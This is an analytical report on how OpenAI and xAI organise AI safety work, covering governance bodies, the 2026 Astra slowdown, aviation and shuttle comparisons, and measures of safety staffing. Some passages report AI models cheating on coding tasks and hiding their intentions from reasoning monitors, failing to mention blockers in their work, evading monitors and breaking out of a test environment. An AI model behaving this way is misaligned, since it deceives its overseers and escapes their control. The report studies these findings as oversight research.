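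### Five questions to ask

1. Who writes the risk assessment? Look for a named person or team, and check whether the same people also have to get the model out.
2. Who decides? Many bodies with "safety" in their name only give advice. It also matters what happens if they do nothing. Where a launch needs a signature, a reviewer with doubts can delay it by waiting. Where it goes ahead unless someone objects, she has to speak up against colleagues who have a deadline.
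3. To whom does each of them report? An assessor is in a weak position if her manager also answers for the launch date.
4. Can the assessor appeal past the head of product or research? The appeal is only useful if it reaches someone who can still stop the launch.
5. Is there a recorded case of a delay? A power that nobody has ever used may not exist in practice. The most telling cases are those in which someone senior wanted to go ahead.

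### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, but the details of who decides on a deployment are still in an appendix of the older document. When it published the newer framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, pointed out in September that the company had not updated the Preparedness Framework for 17 months, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no replacement.

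The framework, together with commitments that OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, divides decisions among three bodies.

| Body | Who sits on it | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders, whom the company's leadership appoints for one year | Recommends |
| OpenAI leadership | The chief executive, or a person he designates | Decides, and can accept any remaining risk |
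| Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit that controls the company | Can demand safeguards or halt the release |

Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and the risk that would remain. OpenAI does not specify who writes either report. Since August 2026 the writers have probably worked under the subject leaders who replaced the single head of preparedness.

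Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group. The group decides some matters itself, such as whether the framework covers a particular model, but it only advises on launches. OpenAI says leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", so it can't stop a launch by staying silent. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which makes the group the first to weigh the inconvenience to the company.

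Leadership also appoints the group's chair, who makes any final decision the group needs to make. OpenAI expects the post to rotate, which brings in people who have not grown used to a risk. But a member who opposed a popular launch then needs the goodwill of the executives she opposed if she wants a second term. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal had led the group for two months. Her term would have ended early in 2026 unless leadership renewed it, and she left the company that July. The framework names neither the chair nor the members, so outsiders can't check how many of them also run research or product teams.

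Under these rules, dividing the Preparedness team in 2026 took away no formal power to stop a release, because the team had none. The first framework, which OpenAI (2023) adopted in December 2023, created both the team and the advisory group, but the 2025 version gives the team no role of its own. This contradicts a common reading of the dispute, including The Next Web's claim that under the old structure "a named team owned that call", meaning the judgment that a model is too dangerous to proceed. The division may have taken away informal influence, since a head of preparedness who objected in public would have been hard to ignore.

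### The board committee

The Safety and Security Committee became more independent in stages. OpenAI's board set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). That September, Zico Kolter became chair and Altman was no longer a member. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

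The October 2025 commitments went further by letting the committee halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the board of the company that sells the products. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter can attend all of that board's meetings and see the information the board gets about AI safety decisions.

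In May 2026 testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He also said that nobody at the company had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee has real power. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why, and the lack of resistance is hard to interpret. Executives may respect the committee, or it may only have asked for delays that mattered little to them.

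The committee depends on others for information. Company leaders brief it on major releases, although OpenAI also promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Part-time directors with no analysts of their own will usually stop a launch only when someone inside the company gives them a reason to. In September 2026, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second nonprofit director who did not sit on that board.

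### Between the assessor and the board

The July 2026 reorganisation affects the people who would have to supply that reason. The Next Web reported that the safety teams now come under Mia Glaese, whose title also covers research. An assessor who thinks a model is unsafe may therefore share a senior manager with the researchers who want to train or release it. Under the framework, the chief executive can also hand the final decision to anyone he chooses, including a head of research.

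The framework gives the assessor a way to bypass her managers. Any employee can raise concerns about how the company applies it, and OpenAI has committed to investigating reports of non-compliance. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details. But the company does not promise to delay a launch until the investigation ends, and assessors have no right under the framework to take a disagreement to the board committee. Leadership can also accept a risk that she considers too high without breaking the rules, so an investigation may find no violation.

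Kolter's committee, at the top of OpenAI, thus has independence and real power, but no body below it is independent. OpenAI could connect the two levels by giving the head of safety a written right to take an objection straight to the committee, and by holding the launch until the committee answered. This would require no extra staff, and all safety researchers could stay in their current teams.

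### The slowdown of August 2026

On 7 August, about a week after the reported split of the Preparedness team, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded the night before, from expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Critical is the higher of the framework's two danger thresholds. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

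OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the slowdown as perhaps the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. In May, Kolter had described two earlier safety delays at OpenAI.

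Eleven days later the company disclosed a wider slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Astra results and a July security incident involving its models and the AI platform Hugging Face.

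OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. It also said that the large run had restarted on 28 August and that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. These posts gave no earlier launch date, so they don't show how late the release itself was.

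The episode gives the new structure some support. People at OpenAI found the problem, and the company acted overnight and told the public the next day. The Next Web suggested judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it, and the August pause would have passed that test. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as what it monitored.

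One of the new rules gives ordinary staff limited authority to stop work. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. People who want to continue have to show that it is safe, so an engineer with doubts doesn't have to persuade an executive before pausing. The rule suits embedded staff, who are close enough to the work to respond in half an hour. OpenAI hasn't explained what happens when the research team thinks the alarm is false and the safety team disagrees.

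But much of the credit for August belongs to earlier work. The threshold dated from April 2025, and a week was hardly enough time for the new subject leaders to design the tests that Astra triggered. OpenAI has not given the dates of the two-week pause, so some of the restraint may have begun before the team was divided. It was also easy to stop then, because the company had a written threshold and had just suffered an embarrassing incident, and no report suggests that a senior manager wanted to carry on. A new reporting line matters most when the head of safety and the head of research disagree, and nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

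OpenAI also did less than its framework literally requires. At the Critical level, the company is supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August it had no such standard, and it continued some of Astra's training under the new controls. OpenAI can reply that it wrote stricter requirements and stopped whatever fell short of them, which is nearly equivalent. It can also say that it had not yet confirmed the rating on 7 August. But OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it had treated earlier models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

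The stronger criticism is that OpenAI wrote the requirements while a nearly finished model was on hold until they were ready, although in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain called the measures "improvised at the moment of need". People who set a standard under those conditions have a reason to choose one that the model can meet.

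OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not identify who made these decisions. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation and Altman or his designate should have decided, but the posts mention neither the group nor the board committee. This omission matters more for the restart than for the pause. Many executives would stop a model after a public incident, but it takes more independence to tell colleagues that their largest training run must wait another month. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone was in a position to do that on 28 August. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the advisory group's recommendation and the date the board committee saw it.

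### Columbia

The investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident shows what can happen to safety staff who depend on the programme they assess. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after a piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in August 2003 that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

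The board found that safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike but went along with the analysis when they should have challenged it. The shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety oversight, and the managers responsible for its schedule and costs could also waive its technical requirements. Engineers who were worried about the wing had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA usually demanded proof of safety.

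The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and would be the only body able to grant waivers from them. It would also verify for itself that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. One of the board's models was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, in which submarine project managers cannot waive a safety requirement on their own.

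OpenAI's advisory group has few of these features. It can't refuse a waiver, because leadership may accept any remaining risk, and leadership also answers for revenue and launch dates. The board committee is closer to the Columbia model, but it lacks the engineers and separate budget that the investigators thought essential. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does put the burden of proof where the investigators wanted it.

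The recommendation allowed safety engineers to work close to the shuttle. NASA now assigns chief engineers and safety officers to its projects, but their authority comes through a chain outside the project manager's control, and they can take disagreements up that chain. Specialists can therefore work with a project every day and remain independent, provided that someone other than the project manager makes decisions about their careers and hears their appeals.

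The comparison with the shuttle is weaker on technical knowledge. The shuttle had detailed written requirements, and foam had struck it on many earlier flights, so an independent body would have had standards to enforce and data to study. An AI developer may see a dangerous ability for the first time in the model it is about to release. A separate authority might then know less than the people who trained the model, which is the best argument for integration.

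### The 737 MAX

Boeing's case comes closer to embedding. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a wrong reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing employees. These employees checked Boeing's designs for the FAA while Boeing managed and paid them.

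In September 2020, the staff of the House transportation committee published the results of an 18-month investigation into the Boeing 737 MAX. Some of the Boeing employees authorized to do certification work for the FAA had known of a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. They also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorized employees who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

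The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, had reported signs of the same pressure in 2019. It recommended that the employees be able to talk to FAA engineers directly without fear of punishment. In December 2020 Congress left the assessors embedded in Boeing, but required the FAA to approve the people chosen for this work and made it unlawful for a supervisor to interfere with them.

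Boeing's assessors had more formal independence than OpenAI's safety staff have, because they owed a duty to the FAA, which could ground the aircraft. But that independence was not enough while Boeing controlled their careers. The House investigators also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts after Boeing objected. A head of safety's right of appeal to the board could fail in the same way if the directors usually sided with the executives.

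Delegation does not always fail, though. The FAA had relied on company employees for decades, and American airlines had very few fatal accidents in the ten years before the MAX crashes. Investigators study disasters, so the public record contains few of the cases in which an embedded engineer stopped a bad design. A more independent assessor might also have missed some of the MAX's technical faults, such as the reliance on one sensor.

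AI also differs from aviation in when the danger begins. An airliner carries no passengers until the regulator has certified it, so control over certification covers most of the danger to the public. An AI model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, which is why OpenAI's August measures applied to training runs. The Delaware commitments let the board committee review development and require safeguards, but the only thing they mention halting is a release. OpenAI has not said whether the committee could also have kept the large training run from restarting.

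## Checking compute, testing time, retention and published research

Anyone who wants to delay a release needs evidence that the model is dangerous, and finding it takes computing power, time and experienced people. Outsiders can learn a little about each of these, and they can read the research a company publishes. They can't tell from these four signs how many hours staff spend on safety, but a company that had quietly cut its safety effort would struggle to keep up all four.

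### Compute

If integration is real, safety projects should get at least as much computing power, or compute, after a safety team closes as before. They might get more, since research teams have the biggest budgets and an embedded researcher may have access to her host team's chips. If the company is instead downsizing its safety work, safety projects will compete with the next model for those chips and usually lose.

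In July 2023, OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years on the problem of aligning AI much smarter than people. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by then, so it did not grow as the company bought more. OpenAI also pledged the compute to a research problem rather than to a team. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. Later accounts often made the promise sound bigger. For example, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) described it as a fifth of the company's computing resources, pledged to the team.

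OpenAI promised safety research a fifth of the compute it had in July 2023, so the promised amount becomes a smaller share of the total as the company's compute grows. If OpenAI had ten times as much compute by the fourth year, that amount would be only 2% of the total, and the company could still meet the literal terms of its promise.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six people familiar with its work, the team never received anything close to 20%. It drew on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023, but one source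 said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the compute, on the oldest hardware.

Whether that broke the promise depends on the schedule, which OpenAI never set. One of Kahn's sources said the team didn't know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI closed the team about ten months into the four years. At an even pace, it should have delivered about 4% of the July 2023 total by then, at least twice what the New Yorker reported if both percentages use the same base. Under the third schedule, 1% or 2% was on track. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still settle the question by publishing how much compute all its teams have used on the problem.

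Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people close to a team that lost its budget fights have reason to be bitter. But six of them agreed on the main point, and Jan Leike made the same complaint under his own name. Most of the sources said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and lost his influence in the company, while one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

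On either account, the shortage came while Superalignment was still a dedicated team, so embedding did not cause it. Kahn reported that about 25 people remained when OpenAI told the team it was reassigning them. If their new teams gave their safety projects even 3% of the company's compute, those projects would have been better supplied than before. OpenAI has not published the share they received.

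Monitoring of the kind OpenAI introduced in August 2026 uses a lot of compute, so a company that counted all of it as safety compute could report a high safety compute share without funding any alignment research. A low share isn't necessarily a problem, because some safety research needs few chips. Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind was short of people rather than compute.

### Testing time

Embedded testers can start work on a model while it is still training, so the last stage of testing, between the finished model and the launch, can get shorter without testing becoming less careful. A company that is cutting back also shortens the last stage, but adds no earlier testing. Journalists mostly hear about the last stage, so the two cases can look the same in the press.

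In the best-known case, OpenAI's safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that September. Critics of integration sometimes cite the figure, which gives their case little support because the testers had that schedule even though OpenAI had dedicated safety teams. Its Preparedness team existed at the time, and Superalignment closed only days after the launch.

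In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days for its newer models. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient. The same month, the company described preparedness work as shared among several teams. The timing is weak evidence that sharing the work this way led to shorter testing, since faster tests and pressure from competitors would shorten the schedule under any structure.

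Duball's later report, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, says the New York Times found that OpenAI ignored staff who had raised security concerns months before its models attacked Hugging Face. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Since the attack began with models breaking out of a test environment, a longer test in the same environment might only have given them more time to escape. The number of testing days is therefore a poor measure if nobody knows how the company ran the tests.

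OpenAI's recent practice is mixed. About four weeks passed between the slowdown of August 2026 and the launch of GPT-6 Astra. That is long by the standard of GPT-4o, but OpenAI spent part of the time building safeguards.

Other releases followed quickly. On its safety news page, OpenAI lists an update on the safety of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October and a document on GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. The Terra document is an addendum to Astra's system card, the report on a model's tests and risks that accompanies a release. An addendum is reasonable if the new model differs little from the old one, because many earlier results will still apply. But a company can then truthfully cite months of testing for a model that testers received last week. To judge that claim, an outsider would need to know which tests the company repeated on the new model.

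### Retention

Integrating safety work into other teams requires people to do it. If a company is sincere about integration, most of the safety staff it moves should stay about as long as their colleagues and keep doing safety work. If it is quietly downsizing, many would leave within a year, and some of those who stayed would switch to other work.

OpenAI has published no list of the people it moved, but research papers name their authors. Twelve people signed Superalignment's December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Sutskever and Leike left when the team closed. Goldman named three others, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, among the safety researchers who had gone by August 2024. At least five of the twelve had left by about three months after the team closed.

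At least two of the others stayed at OpenAI and continued alignment research. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao co-wrote *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, ten months after Superalignment closed. They and their colleagues used one model to monitor another's written reasoning, and caught it cheating on programming tasks. When they trained the monitored model to avoid being caught this way, it often kept cheating and hid its intentions. Superalignment did the same kind of research. Aleksander Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, also co-wrote the paper, so his move to research on reasoning didn't end his safety work.

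The table follows eight people whose teams OpenAI closed or reorganised, or who took over a departing leader's duties.

| Person | Earlier role | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bowen Baker | Author of Superalignment's 2023 paper | Published safety research at OpenAI in 2025 |
| Leo Gao | Author of the same paper | Published safety research at OpenAI in 2025 |
| John Schulman | Took over Leike's duties | Left for Anthropic after about three months |
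| Rosie Campbell | AGI Readiness | Found no suitable job at OpenAI and left |
| Aleksander Mądry | Head of Preparedness | Moved to reasoning research; co-wrote a safety paper in 2025 |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Head of Preparedness | Moved to healthcare applications, then recruiting |
| Joshua Achiam | Head of Mission Alignment | Became chief futurist; left after about five months |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Head of Preparedness | Works on the risks of AI that improves itself |

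Five of the eight went on doing some safety work at OpenAI, though Schulman did so only briefly. That is more than critics of the closures usually suggest, but fewer than the phrase "the work continues" implies. Five in eight can't be treated as a retention rate, because managers and people who publish are overrepresented in the public record. An engineer who spent two years building biological-risk tests and then moved to ChatGPT would not appear among the eight.

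Salib argued in May 2024 that the departures were evidence of neglect. He wrote that OpenAI had the best models to study, so a researcher who believed AI was dangerous would give up a great deal by leaving. He also rejected the idea that Superalignment had become obsolete, arguing that Leike and Sutskever could have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable.

The argument is strongest for people who left for jobs without access to frontier models. It is weaker for those who went to Anthropic, as Leike and Schulman did, because they could do similar research there. Their departures show that they preferred a rival, which can happen even when a company treats people reasonably well. A fair test would compare departure rates for safety staff and for other OpenAI researchers, many of whom also had offers from competitors. If a third of each group left in a year, the closures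 would explain little about the safety departures.

Employees' silence is hard to interpret as well. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise OpenAI or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that the company had never enforced it, and that it would change the paperwork. Those who left quietly before then may have withheld complaints to protect their equity, and some who stayed may have been waiting for their shares.

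### Published research and job adverts

An embedded team can publish as much as a dedicated one, and may have better access to the models it studies. If a company were cutting back its long-term work, the warning sign would be a shift in its publications towards product safety and abuse reports, with fewer papers on how to control future models.

The most direct attempt to measure output is *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which Lennart Finke published in January 2026. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. He used an AI model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a publication as safety work if its safety probability rounded up to one, and fitted a curve to the share of each company's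 publications that were about safety over time.

OpenAI's share was rising and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Anthropic's fell clearly, which surprised Finke. He concluded that OpenAI looked much better than its reputation, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal to Anthropic. Finke wants companies to devote a large share of their research to safety, so he had no obvious reason to look for a result that favored OpenAI.

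The LessWrong version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* calls the study an accurate measurement with a dubious connection to the question behind it. The study counts a short blog post and a year's research equally. OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for its blog than Anthropic does, and an index of papers is different from a blog. The companies' confidence intervals also overlapped or nearly did.

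Readers found two more problems. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate site that Finke's program had not searched, which may explain part of the apparent decline. Finke agreed that he would need a second version. Another reader pointed out that companies keep most of their research on improving language models secret but publish safety work more freely, so a high safety share can reflect secrecy about other work. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main models, which lowers its safety share.

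The numbers for OpenAI are also small. Fifty-nine posts in ten years is about six a year, so reclassifying two posts would change an average year's share by about 33 percentage points. A classifier that uses only titles will also miss safety work inside papers about something else, which is where embedded staff are most likely to publish theirs. The study is evidence against the claim that safety research at OpenAI largely stopped after 2024, but it can't show whether the effort behind that research grew.

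Job adverts might show where a company plans to put its effort next. In an Epoch AI report, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed positions open in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, but they did not count safety roles separately. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. Even if a fifth of those research jobs were in safety, that would be only ten adverts.

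Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advert can produce ten hires or none, and that a team with many openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. Their data also predate the July reorganisation. Their method would still suit this question if someone repeated it with newer adverts and read the duties in each one, because embedded safety jobs often have ordinary research titles. If a company moved its safety teams into research and then stopped advertising for safety skills, that would warn outsiders early that it could be losing safety staff.

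OpenAI has published serious research since the summer of 2026. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can still catch a model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. This is awkward for OpenAI because it suggests that one of the company's main ways of monitoring its models will weaken as they improve. The paper also fits Mark Chen's case for integration, since it is easier to study models at several stages of training when you work close to that training.

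OpenAI also published unflattering test results. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests they were more likely to fail to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. According to passages of the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

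All this is evidence that OpenAI still had capable safety researchers in November 2026, and in the Codex case a safety finding changed a product. It is weaker evidence about the reorganisation. Research takes months, so Wang and colleagues may have begun before July. In June 2024, three weeks after Superalignment closed, OpenAI published a study of the internal workings of GPT-4 whose authors included Sutskever and Leike. Counting papers that month would have wrongly suggested that the team was healthy.

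The mix of subjects should be tracked over a longer period. Of nine items on OpenAI's safety news page between 7 October and 9 November, only one, on detecting misalignment in frontier models, has a title that clearly suggests alignment research. The rest concern particular models, abuse, access, teenagers' safety, rules for model behaviour and a tool for stopping AI workloads. A month of news items is a poor sample of research, but the balance matches what Altman and Greg Brockman promised after Leike resigned. Kahn wrote that they would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work on making future ones safe. If they have kept to that plan, OpenAI's safety work may have grown while the kind of research Superalignment did became a smaller share of it.

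### What to ask a company for

Most of these doubts come from missing definitions, and a company could resolve them by providing a page of figures. The information requested in the table would be enough to test most claims that safety work is integrated into product and research teams.

| Ask for | In this form | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Full-time equivalents (FTEs) for each kind of safety work, on the same date every year, under a published definition | New classifier engineers can offset the loss of alignment researchers |
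| Compute | The share of all compute that goes to safety research, with monitoring of models listed separately | Monitoring can make up most of the share |
| Testing days | The dates when testers got their first version and the final version, the launch date, and the tests they skipped or carried over | A short final stage can follow long earlier testing, or none |
| Staff movements | For each team closed, how many people stayed after six and twelve months, and how much of their time went to safety | The company can count everyone it moved as continuing the work |

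The figures are more useful together. Suppose a company reports that all 20 members of a disbanded team still work on safety full time, but compute for safety research has fallen by half. Those researchers may be unable to run their experiments. If compute has instead held steady but half of the 20 have left, the company may have found it easier to buy chips than to replace experienced researchers.

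A company can have legitimate reasons to keep such figures private. Exact compute budgets would help competitors, and figures for a team of six could identify individuals. Publishing percentages and rounded numbers instead would avoid most of that harm. The company could also show the full records to an outside assessor, who would publish only whether the records support the claim. OpenAI already has four outside organisations working on site, and any of them could ask what happened to the Preparedness team's members.

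### What the rules already require

No rule now in force makes a frontier developer publish the four figures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest. It is voluntary, and companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, companies with the most capable models should define who is responsible for managing severe risks and give those people appropriate staff, money, information and compute. That covers two of the four requests in principle. But the code sets no amounts, and companies send their detailed reports to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only summaries.

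The code is stricter about responsibilities. It asks companies to have a senior executive support and monitor the management of these risks, and that person should not also run research or product development. OpenAI signed the code, but since July 2026 its safety teams have been under a vice president of research and safety, so to follow the code it would have to give the monitoring job to someone else. The AI Office can ask OpenAI whether it has done this, but the public mostly can't.

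Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance that makes sure staff follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to disclose how many people did the assessments, how long they took, or how much compute they used, so a company could close every dedicated safety team and still comply if it described its new arrangements accurately.

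SB 53 contains a useful definition. Its special protection for whistleblowers covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coverage depends on a person's duties, so a specialist in a product team qualifies on the same terms as a member of a dedicated team. Companies that say they have no settled definition of safety staff could start by counting the people this one covers, though that would leave out many who work on long-range research or everyday abuse.

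In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set a 30-day government review period for the most capable models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). In August, the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Only companies that chose to take part would know the details. Thirty days of government access would be longer than OpenAI's own staff had to test GPT-4o, but outsiders can't tell what happens in that time or which models go through the review.

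The newest commitment, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, sounds most like a staffing rule. Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, and it is usually called the White House accord. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company is to have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that hears from all of them.

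In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee meet by then. The December list of companies includes SpaceX instead of xAI.

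The accord does not settle what counts as a team. Neither the account of its four layers nor the December statement specifies a minimum size or whether members must work on safety full time. The board committee is to receive the team's reports, but neither document names the manager who sets the team members' priorities and pay. Three engineers who meet once a week could apparently qualify, as could an existing group under a new name, so OpenAI could meet the deadline without hiring anyone or reversing any of its closures.

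The team's purpose also differs from that of the teams OpenAI closed. Under the accord, it checks that controls work, much like internal audit in other businesses. It isn't required to do alignment research or invent tests for new dangers, so setting up the team by the deadline would not amount to rebuilding Superalignment or prove that a company invests in safety research.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes very different forms that an internal audit team could take. The team can examine a particular model's tests and safeguards, the security of the systems around the model, or the company's governance, including who can stop a release. The company can staff the team itself, combine a chief auditor with outside specialists, or outsource the whole function. If it outsources the whole function, it might employ almost nobody on its "internal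 team". An audit of governance would be the most useful for checking a claim that safety work has been integrated into other teams, since the auditors could trace the people from a closed team and ask how they now spend their time.

Compliance will also be hard to enforce. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. When the companies announce their teams, reporters could ask each one how many full-time members its team has, what jobs they held before and which executive decides their pay. A company that has actually staffed its team should be able to answer the same day.

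## xAI: the claim that safety is everyone's job

SpaceX has agreed to form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, although its chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed safety departments as powerless. SpaceX took over xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. That month, after reports that xAI's safety staff had gone, Musk wrote that safety there was everyone's job. xAI had almost no safety staff at the time, whereas OpenAI, which also says it integrates safety work into other teams, has about 200 people working on safety.

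### Two or three people

xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, two people told Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin for the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people. Musk and xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions.

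The figure leaves out some people who did safety work. A few senior leaders oversaw product safety and the model's behaviour, and X, the social network that merged with xAI in March 2025, had its own safety teams. xAI's number would therefore be higher under the broad definition used to reach OpenAI's figure of 200, though probably still small.

Three of the senior leaders announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led work on the safety of the model's training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on its personality and behaviour. None gave a reason. Some accounts confuse these exits with a larger wave of departures in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led both research and safety, left in that wave.

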